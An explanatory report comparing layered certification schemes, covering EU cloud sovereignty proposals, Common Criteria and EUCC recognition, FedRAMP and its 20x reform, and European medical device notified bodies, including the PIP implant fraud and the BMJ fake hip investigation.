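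They worry about losing service as well as secrecy. In May 2025, reports suggested that Microsoft had cut off the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who was under US sanctions. Microsoft's president denied that the company had stopped serving the court. Either way, the case drew attention to how much a European institution can depend on a company that must obey American sanctions.

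The governments that signed the 2022 paper objected that the clause would exclude too many companies and put political criteria into a technical scheme. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU agreed, and complained with other US industry groups that ENISA had developed the scheme without enough transparency. Critics also called the clause protectionist. The scheme's voluntary status did little to reassure them because states can use NIS2 to make the highest level compulsory for whole sectors, and public buyers elsewhere might copy the requirement.

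The most serious objection is that ownership rules could weaken security. Baltic and eastern European states face regular Russian cyberattacks, and Bômont notes that they want the most advanced protection they can buy off the shelf, which often comes from American firms. A rule that forces a ministry to move to a weaker provider protects it from American court orders but leaves it more exposed to Russian intruders. Excluding the largest bidders would probably also raise prices, at least until European providers had grown.

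Eckhardt and Hoffmann think it makes sense in the current geopolitical situation to promote secure services that also support Europe's digital sovereignty. But they find economic disadvantages and legal problems in putting sovereignty requirements into the cloud scheme. They propose changing the Cybersecurity Act, NIS2 and the procurement rules instead, and issuing guidelines for "sovereign" cloud services in the meantime.

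### Which requirements concern security?

The Cybersecurity Act does not settle whether access to data under foreign law is a security problem. Its schemes must protect the confidentiality and availability of data and guard against unauthorised access or disclosure. But if an American court orders an American company to hand over a French hospital's records, the disclosure is lawful in the United States and may be unlawful in France, so whether it counts as unauthorised depends on which country's law applies.

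Keeping data in the EU makes it easier for European authorities to inspect the servers, but does little against a foreign order addressed to the company that runs them, which is why the Commission went beyond data location. Encryption with keys that only the customer holds protects stored data better. It helps less when the provider has to process the data, because most software needs to read the data it processes.

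Rules on headquarters and ownership improve security by reducing the chance that a foreign government can compel a provider to disclose data or suspend a service. They don't affect whether the provider installs updates promptly or notices an intruder. A badly run company with European shareholders would pass the ownership test, which is a good reason to report its result separately from the technical grade. The test's value also depends on the customer. A defence ministry may have more to fear from a foreign intelligence agency than from a ransomware gang, but the reverse is probably true for a small hospital.

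One practical advantage of ownership rules is that a certifier can check a shareholding against company records, whereas nobody can test in advance whether a provider would resist a foreign court. A strict ownership limit can serve as a proxy for that resistance, although a company can meet the limit and still depend on foreign technology. Bômont says the large American providers have developed "sovereign" regional services that formally comply with European specifications. These services give real technical protection but can't fully remove the risk of outside interference, and they take customers from the European competitors that the rules were partly meant to help.

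### The revision of the Cybersecurity Act

Two proposals from 2026 would move sovereignty out of cybersecurity certification. The first, the European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), was published on 20 January and would replace the 2019 Act. Certification would stay voluntary by default, and Cullen International notes that the schemes would address only technical risks. A separate part of the proposal deals with suppliers from countries that the EU considers a cybersecurity concern. Developing a scheme would take 12 months by default, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, whereas the first draft of the cloud scheme is already more than five years old.

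States would keep the power to make certification compulsory under their own law, and the Commission's explanatory memorandum leaves them free to take further action on national security. The proposal also has rules for harmonising national schemes with European ones. A state that wants an ownership rule could no longer seek it through a European certification scheme and would need another legal basis. That restriction should make the cloud scheme easier to adopt, because opponents would have less reason to fear its top level. It doesn't by itself solve the problem of a scheme like SecNumCloud, which combines technical and ownership requirements in a single qualification.

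National governments broadly welcomed the changes to certification, according to the Council of the European Union's *Progress report on the Cybersecurity Act 2* (22 May 2026). They liked that certification was voluntary, but wanted more say in the process and questioned some of the deadlines. Several entered formal reservations on other matters, including how the EU would identify high-risk suppliers, and several asked the Council's lawyers whether the proposal had the right legal basis. Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, planned a compromise text on certification for early June, and Ireland was to take over the negotiations in July.

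### Four levels of sovereignty

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would create a separate scale for sovereignty. The Commission argues in its explanatory memorandum that cybersecurity certification can deal with technical criteria but is not suited to concerns beyond them. It also promises that work on the cloud scheme will resume. The new scale has four "Union assurance levels", which differ in purpose from the three levels of the Cybersecurity Act. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, and the first three levels differ mainly as follows.

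| Union assurance level | Who checks | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider, with review by a national authority unless it is a small or medium-sized company | Yes, with an establishment, infrastructure and customer data in the EU |
| 2 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Yes, if it shows that foreign governments can't access data or disrupt the service |
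| 3 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | No, unless the Commission has recognised its home country |

Level 4 is for the most critical uses. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The exception at level 3 requires, among other things, that the provider's home country have adequate data protection, lack the power to make the provider disrupt its service, and open its public procurement to European cloud companies. The last condition concerns trade more than security.

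Some criteria cover software and cybersecurity rather than ownership. From level 2 upwards, providers must list their software components and have the source code of security-relevant parts from foreign manufacturers audited. They also need a cybersecurity certificate of at least the "substantial" level under the European cloud scheme. Until that scheme exists, national cybersecurity schemes apply instead, so SecNumCloud and C5 could supply the technical evidence for the new levels.

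### What states could still add

Under the proposal, each state would assess which public activities matter for "public order" and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. This category includes defence, policing and parts of healthcare and energy. The Commission would specify the method and could set the level itself if it considered a state's choice inappropriate. Other public bodies would have to use services recognised at level 1. Buyers could depart from these rules if no adequate service existed, if a recent tender had failed, or if compliance would cost disproportionately more.

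A state could thus choose how strict to be within the common scale, but the proposal gives it no express right to add a fifth level or set a lower cap on foreign shareholders. The proposal also has no article ending national sovereignty schemes in the way the Cybersecurity Act ends national cybersecurity schemes. The Commission's reasons suggest that it wants the common scheme to replace them. It describes national sovereignty measures as a risk to the single market and says that it chose a regulation to "fully harmonise the regulatory framework for cloud computing services". Unless Parliament and the Council clarify the point, France could argue that its ownership caps still apply, and a provider could dispute this.

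*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion 2026), written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, warns that the levels may become a maximum for sovereignty requirements when they should be a minimum. About 70 percent of public-sector activities would fall outside the public-order category and stay at level 1. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a city council in this group could require level 3. The Commission's memorandum calls level 1 a "minimum requirement" for such buyers, but the article omits the word "minimum". Irion also objects that level 2 leaves room for American providers, whereas most foreign critics make the opposite complaint.

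The proposal was still going through the legislative process when the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) on 18 November 2026. Several EU organisations supported it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory. Taking sovereignty out of the cybersecurity scheme has moved the dispute over sovereignty to a new law, but governments can now negotiate over it without holding up the technical requirements.

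Under the new scale, providers at levels 2 to 4 would also choose and pay their own auditors, which is a familiar weakness in conformity assessment. The fee could not depend on the result, and an auditor could not have audited the same provider under these rules in the previous ten years. These limits are sensible, but Gujarat also made plants change auditors regularly, and false reports were still common there. A provider that failed one audit could try another firm, since it would send the national authority a positive audit opinion with the supporting evidence, and no article requires it to reveal an earlier negative one.

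Other states would have 60 days to examine a proposed recognition, and if they objected, the Commission could make the final decision. This is a stronger check than most mutual recognition schemes provide, if the other authorities have the staff to read the evidence. After recognition, only the country where the provider has its main establishment could enforce the rules. An authority elsewhere that suspected a breach could ask that country to investigate and expect an answer within two months, but it could not itself withdraw the recognition or restrict the service.

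## Common Criteria and FedRAMP, two layered schemes in use

While the EU argued about its cloud scheme, two other layered schemes were already in use. Common Criteria is an international method for evaluating the security of IT products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. More than thirty countries accept each other's Common Criteria certificates, but only up to a stated level. FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program) operates within the US government. Agencies share a single security assessment of each cloud service, and the Defense Department adds requirements for its more sensitive data.

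### What a Common Criteria certificate covers

In the 1990s, governments merged American, Canadian and European evaluation rules so that vendors could build to one framework, as Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) recounts. An evaluation starts with the security target, a document that sets out what the product protects, against which threats and by what means. A licensed laboratory then tests the product and examines the vendor's evidence against that document. A national certifier, often the government's cybersecurity agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

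Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, grade how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At EAL1, the laboratory mainly tests whether the security functions behave as specified. At EAL2, it also studies design information and the developer's own tests, and at EAL4 it reviews source code. EAL7 requires mathematical proofs about the design. A higher level doesn't mean the product has more or stronger security functions.

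A certificate also doesn't mean that the vendor chose a realistic threat. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002, but the requirements behind it assumed a well-managed, non-hostile community of users. The certificate was accurate, but it was of little use to a buyer who planned to put the system on the open internet.

Buyers can limit this freedom with a protection profile, which sets security requirements for a category of products, such as firewalls or electronic passports. Without one, the vendor largely decides what the laboratory will examine. *Common Criteria Embrace, Reform, Extend* (2011), an industry discussion paper, says that vendors had used security targets to draw very specific boundaries around the evaluated parts of their products, which had confused customers and eroded mutual recognition. This criticism carries some weight because the paper otherwise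 defends Common Criteria and supports more recognition of certificates.

### Why the ceiling on recognition fell

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement must accept each other's certificates up to a set assurance level. Above that level, a member may require an evaluation by its own certifier. According to the 2011 paper, 15 of the 26 member countries could issue certificates, and the rest only accepted them.

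According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, members recognise a certificate above the ceiling as if it had been issued at the ceiling. If the ceiling is EAL2, another country must treat an EAL5 product as if it had passed at EAL2, and can then decide whether to ask for more.

The evaluation laboratory company atsec (2012) pointed out that a vendor can spread the cost of a recognised evaluation over a worldwide market, while a customer who demands a deeper one outside the arrangement has to bear the whole cost. A government therefore has good reason to ask whether it needs the extra depth. A small country may have to settle for the arrangement's ceiling, because no vendor will pay for a separate evaluation to reach its few buyers.

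Until 2014, members recognised assurance up to EAL4. The CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) describes a meeting in Paris in September 2012 at which they agreed to change their approach. They wanted governments, vendors and laboratories to write "collaborative" protection profiles together, and expected these to make evaluations more repeatable and comparable. Under the revised arrangement of 2014, members recognise assurance up to EAL4 only if the evaluation follows a collaborative profile, and up to EAL2 otherwise.

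The members thus stopped promising to trust deep evaluations that laboratories had carried out in different ways. Two unnamed countries objected to the EAL2 limit in 2012, and some laboratories disliked the change too. In atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), an evaluator with 30 years' experience argued that officials should have been raising the standard of their laboratories instead of trying to get reliable results from detailed instructions, and that an evaluation reduced to a checklist "has no value at all".

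A checklist can catch a missing safeguard, but identical tests give every laboratory the same blind spots. Relying on the evaluator's judgement instead is difficult because the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* observes that one party often bears the cost of protection while another bears the risk of failure. A precise profile limits how lenient a laboratory can be, but it also leaves a good laboratory less room to investigate beyond the required tests.

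### The European agreement and its successor

European governments had a closer arrangement, known as SOG-IS after the committee of officials behind it. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* records that this arrangement also lowered the highest assurance level at which members recognised each other's certificates.

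| Arrangement | General ceiling | Recognition above it |
|---|---|---|
| European agreement, 1999 | EAL7, for certificates from a few named countries | None needed |
| European agreement, 2010 | EAL4 | Up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices |
| Worldwide arrangement before 2014 | EAL4 | None |
| Worldwide arrangement since 2014 | EAL2 | Up to EAL4 under a collaborative profile |

Smart cards kept the higher limit because the participating agencies had worked out a detailed common method for attacking them. The agencies were also selective about whose certificates they accepted. Italy, Sweden and Norway gained recognition for general certificates up to EAL4, but in 2014 BSI's list of recognised issuers for high-level smart card certificates contained only France, Britain, the Netherlands and Spain. Recognising certifiers separately for each kind of work seems a better way to set a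 ceiling than applying one level to every product.

The EU has since replaced the national schemes with a European one, EUCC, under the Cybersecurity Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) applied from 27 February 2025 and gave certifiers another year to finish evaluations started under national rules. According to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, the national schemes could not issue new certificates from March 2026. Governments gave up their own schemes for products but not for cloud services, probably because they had already recognised each other's product certificates for decades and the change affected no rules on foreign ownership.

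EUCC certificates come at two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on a five-step scale of how capable an attacker the product must resist. Steps 1 and 2 count as substantial, and steps 3 to 5 as high. Every member state must accept all of these certificates, so the EU no longer has a ceiling on recognition. It now limits issuance instead, and certifiers may normally issue certificates at steps 4 and 5 only where the EU has an agreed evaluation method, as it does for smart cards.

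The regulation is also meant to hold certifiers to a similar standard. It bans self-assessment and separates testing from certification. Certifiers that issue high-level certificates must be assessed by their peers at least every five years, and the EU's cybersecurity agency publishes the reports, including negative ones. The assessors visit laboratories and interview evaluators, but the articles on peer assessment don't require them to repeat a random sample of evaluations, the check Duflo and colleagues used in Gujarat. The agency must also publish every certificate and whether it is valid, suspended or withdrawn, but refused applications aren't on the list of what it must publish.

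Private certifiers now compete for this work. atsec's *Our First EUCC Certificate* announced a certificate at the substantial level for a program that erases files. atsec's certifier has also approved two laboratories in its own group, in Sweden and Germany, and plans to work with both. The laboratories still need accreditation and authorisation in their own countries. Nothing suggests that their work is poor, but a certifier that rejects a sister company's evaluation costs its own group money, so the first peer assessments of such pairs will be worth reading.

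atsec's account of its earlier work gives a rare glimpse of how vendors used recognition. It completed about 240 evaluations under three national schemes, and 52 of the products reached the US government's list of compliant products.

| National scheme | atsec evaluations | Products on the US list |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 122 | 4 |
| Sweden | 91 | 33 |
| Italy | 23 | 15 |

Vendors aiming at the American market evidently went to Sweden and Italy far more often than to Germany. Leniency is only one possible reason. The US list requires an evaluation against an approved protection profile, and some certifiers may have been quicker or more willing to work with those profiles. Choosing a certifier for such reasons is harmless, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from forum shopping.

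Recognition also allows supplements that reuse the common evaluation. Protection profiles often contain optional features, and the American programme that approves commercial products for protecting classified data may require some of them. The laboratory tests those features in the same evaluation, so a vendor that plans ahead has little extra work.

### How American agencies share one cloud assessment

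FedRAMP applies the same idea to cloud services. GSA, the agency that runs the programme, describes it in *Cloud Security* as a government-wide approach to assessing, authorising and continuously monitoring these services. There are three main baselines, Low, Moderate and High, and which one applies depends on how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability could do. Each baseline is a list of controls, which are specific safeguards or procedures, such as a second login factor for administrators or a yearly rehearsal of the plan for handling an intrusion.

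On the older route, known as Rev5, a provider documents how it meets each control and hires an accredited assessor to check. A federal agency reviews the results and authorises the service for its own use. FedRAMP then reviews the package and lists the service, and other agencies can use the same evidence. Since 2022, federal law has required agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service and remains responsible for the risk.

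Agencies had a reason to wait for someone else to go first, because the first agency does most of the work and later ones get most of the benefit. Providers could also get stuck, since they needed an authorisation to win a customer and a customer to get an authorisation. The Department of Veterans Affairs eased this problem in July 2026 by clarifying that vendors don't need an existing certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

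A common baseline does little good if buyers can ignore it, and some agencies sometimes bypassed FedRAMP. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 24 large agencies in 2019, and 15 reported that they didn't always use FedRAMP when they authorised cloud services.

### What the Defense Department adds

The Defense Department has its own scale. Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information, level 4 covers controlled but unclassified information, level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information and some national security systems, and level 6 covers information classified as secret. For level 4, a provider can start from a FedRAMP Moderate authorisation and show that it also meets the department's additional requirements, called FedRAMP+. Salesforce, for example, used this route to get a provisional level 4 authorisation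 for its government cloud from DISA, the department's information systems agency.

When DISA published its first guide to these levels in 2015, FedRAMP's Moderate baseline contained 325 controls. The Defense Department added roughly 40 for level 4, so a provider that met the Moderate baseline already had evidence for almost nine tenths of the level 4 controls. The current Moderate baseline has 323 controls.

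The department has also cut some of its additional requirements. A later revision of the guide, the first in almost five years, reduced the differences from FedRAMP and gave more guidance on accepting FedRAMP authorisations, according to PubKGroup's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services*. Schellman, a commercial assessor, lists 26 entries that the department removed from its table of defence-specific requirements. Several were ordinary FedRAMP controls for which the department had set its own values.

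Controls count as fully reused in the nine-tenths figure even when the department requires a stricter setting. For example, FedRAMP might let a provider disable unused accounts after 90 days, while the department requires 35. The provider can reuse its description of the process, but it must change the setting and prove that the change works.

Counting controls also hides large differences in their cost. DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2015) has separate rules for level 5 on where providers keep data and how they isolate it from other customers' data. A provider might meet a logging requirement in a week, while physical separation can mean building and staffing a second set of data centres. The count is therefore better evidence of how little assessors need to repeat than of what it costs a provider to move up a level.

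These additions preserve the baseline evidence because the department asks for more safeguards or stricter settings, and seldom for different proof of something FedRAMP has already checked. It can do this more easily than a foreign government could because both layers draw on the same federal catalogue of controls and the department's chief information officer sits on FedRAMP's board.

### FedRAMP 20x

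FedRAMP began a reform called 20x in 2025 to make certification faster and less dependent on long written descriptions. Providers show that they meet a set of Key Security Indicators, short statements of a security result, and automate as much of the evidence as they can. In its guidance for the first pilot, FedRAMP told providers to plan to validate their security continuously and share the evidence with agencies through a software interface. An agency could then check whether a safeguard is working now instead of relying on a report from the last assessment. Providers on this route don't need an agency sponsor.

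A second pilot, for Moderate services, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first pilot authorisations on 6 March. Bennet (2026) reports in *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* that FedRAMP finalised the permanent rules in June. The rules replace the old labels with classes: A for pilots, B for Low, C for Moderate and D for High.

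In November 2026 the AI company Perplexity became the first to complete the full class C process, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026). The reform is therefore in operation but has little track record. FedRAMP plans to pilot class D between October 2026 and March 2027. It also plans to stop accepting new Rev5 certifications for services built for the cloud by the end of September 2027. The most sensitive services would then have to move to the new method soon after its first trial at their level.

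### Waiting times and costs

FedRAMP (2025) reported that it was processing Rev5 packages faster than its 30-day target. This is an improvement for providers who used to wait in a long queue, but the target covers only FedRAMP's own review, not the months a provider spends preparing its systems, hiring an assessor and satisfying an agency.

Costs are harder to estimate. In figures GAO published in January 2024, agencies and providers put the cost of an authorisation at anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Part of this range comes from differences in how they counted costs. A provider that needs to rebuild its service for the government will also spend far more than one whose service already meets the controls.

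Vendors' main complaint about Common Criteria is about updating products after certification. According to the 2011 industry paper, even a minor change to a product could lead to costly recertification, so often only an earlier version had a certificate. EUCC still requires the products sold under a certificate to be strictly identical to the one certified, although a certificate can also cover the developer's procedure for issuing patches. When someone finds a serious flaw, a vendor without such a procedure may have to choose between the certified version and a safer, uncertified one.

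### Security failures in certified products and services

In 2017, academic researchers discovered that a widely used Infineon software library for smart card chips generated weak encryption keys. With enough computing power, an attacker could work out a private key from its public key. The chips had passed Common Criteria evaluation at a high level. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards until their holders updated them, and cards in other countries had the same flaw. Recognizing a shared evaluation had saved each government the cost of doing its own, but it also meant that they all missed the flaw that evaluation had missed.

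FedRAMP's clearest failure came in 2023, when hackers linked to China read State and Commerce department email through Microsoft's Exchange Online, which agencies used under a FedRAMP authorisation. The hackers had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's systems let the key open business and government accounts too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. An assessor examining the government service may have had little reason to look at how Microsoft managed keys for consumer accounts.

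The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for more detailed activity logs and written its own alert based on them. Microsoft then investigated and found other victims. In this one case, an agency's additional check caught something that the shared assessment missed, and other customers benefited too.

Officials can also reuse an authorisation without reading the documents behind it. In 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general examined how the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had approved systems that ran on commercial cloud services. The cloud services had the required authorisations, but the approving officials hadn't reviewed all the documents describing the remaining risks. The second layer depends on those officials to decide whether a service that is acceptable in general is acceptable for their own data, so it adds little in practice if they skip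 that step.

None of these failures shows that uncertified products are just as safe. *sec-certs* (2023) took a broader approach, using software to match Common Criteria certificates with public records of vulnerabilities. It found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities, which suggests that some parts of an evaluation matter more than others. This correlation may partly reflect the type of product, since a smart card contains far less software than an operating system and so has fewer places for flaws, whatever its certificate requires.

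### Do the schemes mostly check paperwork?

Critics of Common Criteria told Route Fifty in 2007 that it examined the process behind a product more than the product itself. The method doesn't require a product to be secure in any general sense, only to meet the claims made for it. FedRAMP's critics similarly complain that security plans run to hundreds of pages and describe a system as it was when they were written.

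Defenders can answer that documents are often the right thing to check. A laboratory can't test every future version of a product, so it makes sense to ask whether the vendor controls who may change the source code and how it handles reports of flaws. EUCC also requires independent functional testing and a vulnerability assessment for every product, and at the higher steps evaluators attack the product themselves. The paperwork objection is therefore much stronger against shallow evaluations than deep ones, and under the worldwide ceiling of 2014, members must now automatically recognize mainly the shallower ones.

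It is harder to tell whether these schemes make products safer. GAO's 2006 audit of the American Common Criteria scheme, *Information Assurance*, found that independent testing had benefits, but that a lack of performance measures made it difficult to show that evaluations had improved security. Neither scheme has been tested in an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

FedRAMP 20x partly addresses the paperwork objection by replacing written descriptions with live evidence. Automated checks are good at showing that every administrator uses a second login factor or that no storage folder is open to the public. They are less likely to reveal a forgotten key in a part of the company that nobody connected to the monitoring. Providers may also learn to satisfy the indicators without improving anything else, as vendors once learned to write convenient security targets.

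Outsiders will need data to tell whether that happens. In July 2026, FedRAMP added a public status for services that are fixing problems and a history of each service's certification, so an agency can now see when another agency's supplier has had problems. In the same update, it stopped publishing how many agencies reuse each authorisation, the most direct public measure of whether the programme saves work.

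## European medical device certification by competing private bodies

Private certifiers have competed to certify medical devices in Europe since the 1990s, whereas they have only recently begun to compete for Common Criteria work. The EU sets common safety requirements for all medical devices, from sticking plasters to pacemakers. For products above the lowest risk class, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can add the CE mark and start selling. The manufacturer can choose any notified body designated for that kind of product, in any member state, and pays that body's fee. Every other member state has to accept the certificate.

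The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system, such as how the company buys materials and handles complaints. It also reviews technical documents about the device, including the clinical evidence. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes four risk classes, from class I (lowest risk) to class III (highest), and the review becomes more thorough as the risk rises.

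National governments can add little to the European requirements. A country can't require a second safety assessment before a certified device goes on sale. It can choose the language of the instructions, decide whether patients need a prescription, and use its safeguard power against a dangerous product. It also decides what its health service will pay for. If the health service refuses to buy an implant without better trial data, it in effect adds a national requirement, but only for its own purchases. Otherwise, patients in every country depend on the certifier the manufacturer chose.

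### The breast implant fraud

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. Many of the implants were filled with industrial silicone. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, as the notified body to audit its quality system (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017).

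TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It checked the company's procedures and documents, which described an approved medical gel, but didn't test any implants or go through the business records. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the truth from the auditors, and the advance notice gave them time to do so.

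The French medicines regulator found PIP's fraud in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. Ten years earlier, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had inspected PIP and sent it a warning letter about how it made its saline implants, but the company kept its European certificate throughout this period.

The PIP case is better evidence that the baseline check was shallow than that manufacturers shouldn't choose their certifiers, although it is often cited for the second point. TÜV Rheinland was well known, and PIP doesn't seem to have picked it as the most lenient body available. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would not by itself have led them to count PIP's drums of silicone.

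### What the courts required of TÜV Rheinland

PIP became insolvent, so injured women looked for someone else who could pay. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a case referred by the German courts, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. The directive then in force allowed unannounced visits but did not require them. However, once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take the steps needed to ensure that the manufacturer met the requirements, according to Scottish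 Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*.

This duty is weak against a manufacturer that conceals evidence well. In Schmitt's favour, the court did say that notified bodies exist to protect patients. But it left national courts to decide whether a patient could claim damages from a notified body, as Palmer and Campbell (2017) note in their commentary on the case.

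National courts had already disagreed about certifiers' duties, according to *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance* (2017), and the disagreement continued. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. A certifier could therefore have to pay large damages in only one of the two countries, even though its certificate had the same legal effect in both.

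Liability law thus works a little like a national supplement. France can't order a German certifier to inspect more thoroughly, but the prospect of having to compensate French patients gives the certifier a reason to do so. The incentive is unpredictable and slow. The Paris ruling came eleven years after the fraud ended.

### A fake hip offered to 14 certifiers

In 2012, undercover reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph tested the choice of certifier more directly. They posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and invented an all-metal hip replacement based on a model that had been recalled for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). There were 78 notified bodies at the time (BMJ editorial,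 reposted by the blog Schiwago, 2012).

A reviewer passed the hip implant's design as acceptable even though the reporters' file stated that it released potentially toxic levels of metal into the body, according to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices*. Two certifiers in Turkey, which applies the CE system although it is outside the EU, reportedly offered to loosen requirements to speed up the process. Many of the certification bodies advertised themselves as cheap and fast.

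*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes reporters' meeting in Seoul with a firm that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. The firm had more than 1,000 clients and promised a "competitive" fee. "We only focus on how to help our clients," one employee told the reporters.

The investigation can't show how many certifiers would have approved the hip. Most of the contacts were about quotations, and a certifier might still have rejected the hip after a technical review, despite a salesperson's promise. SGS, one of the companies named, told the Telegraph that it would have found the problem in its review and refused the CE mark, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*. The hip had no factory, so nobody could complete a real inspection. The reporters also didn't choose the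 14 bodies at random, and they may have picked those they thought would give them a good story.

For forum shopping, though, the most lenient certifier matters more than the average one, and 14 enquiries were enough to find people willing to help with a product whose own file described a serious danger. The rules made this easier. The BMJ (2012) told a British parliamentary committee that the rules let notified bodies decide how much clinical data even the riskiest devices needed. Two bodies could therefore lawfully ask for very different evidence.

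### Safety alerts in Europe and the United States

In a 2016 BMJ cohort study, Hwang and colleagues looked for a difference in results. They identified 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

| First approval | Devices | With an alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
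| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

Devices approved first in the EU had an estimated 2.9 times the rate of alerts and recalls, after adjusting for device type, company size and several other factors. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is quite uncertain.

The cause is harder to determine. Manufacturers decide where to launch, and they may have taken their riskier or less tested designs to Europe first. An alert also depends on somebody noticing and reporting a problem, so counting alerts is different from counting injuries. The sample came partly from press releases, so it represents the devices companies considered worth announcing.

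Even if the difference comes entirely from regulation, competition between certifiers may explain only part of it. For high-risk devices, the FDA generally wanted evidence that the device worked for patients, while Europe asked for safety and "performance". Prescrire, a French journal that reviews treatments independently of industry, describes performance as compliance with technical specifications rather than proof of clinical benefit. So even a strict certifier applying the European rules could have approved a device that the FDA would have refused.

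Every device in the study had a CE mark, so those approved first in the United States had passed both FDA review and European certification by the time they reached European patients. Their lower alert rate could also be because two differently designed checks catch more problems than one, or because manufacturers sent their safer products to the FDA first.

Other evidence is thin. A consultancy compared European and American recalls from 2005 to 2009 and found similar rates, but the US device industry's trade association paid for the work and it was not peer reviewed. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, also describes an attempt to examine British safety alerts, in which researchers asked manufacturers about 192 withdrawn or recalled devices, including who had approved them and on what clinical data. Only four supplied the information.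 If nobody can connect failed devices to the bodies that approved them, a careless certifier has little reason to fear for its reputation.

### Joint assessments and the 2017 regulations

The first reform after the PIP scandal was to stop leaving oversight of each notified body to its home authority alone. From 2013, officials from the Commission and two other member states joined the home authority when it assessed a notified body. The officials from other member states had a reason to look carefully because patients in their countries would use the devices that the body certified. The home authority still made the decision, but now under the scrutiny of the visiting officials.

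In the same year, the Commission recommended that notified bodies inspect manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. Some bodies stopped certifying medical devices or lost the right to certify riskier ones, and roughly 60 bodies remained by 2017.

The EU then replaced its directives with two regulations, one for medical devices and one for diagnostic tests such as those for HIV. Both date from 2017, but the first applied only from May 2021 and the second from May 2022. They require more clinical evidence, and they required every notified body to apply again for designation and undergo a joint assessment. For certain high-risk devices, an independent expert panel also gives an opinion on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.

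Several rules deal with the behaviour that the undercover reporters encountered. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. It must disclose any earlier refusal, and a notified body must tell the others when an applicant withdraws before a decision. These rules prevent the worst case in the invented example of three certifiers, where a refused applicant quietly tried them all. Notified bodies must now also carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years, and a lead auditor should normally stop visiting the same manufacturer after three years.

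The manufacturer still chooses the certifier and pays it. The reform tries to make all certifiers strict enough that the choice matters less.

Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified for medical devices when the first regulation took effect. By December 2025 there were 51, about a third fewer than in 2012. Some bodies may not have reapplied because it cost too much for the business they expected, so the decline doesn't prove that lenient bodies left.

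### Queues, fees and missing devices

The new rules also applied to devices already on the market, so thousands of them needed new certificates from a much smaller group of certifiers. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the medical devices regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. The EU postponed the deadlines to avoid shortages. Many older devices can now stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, while awaiting new certificates.

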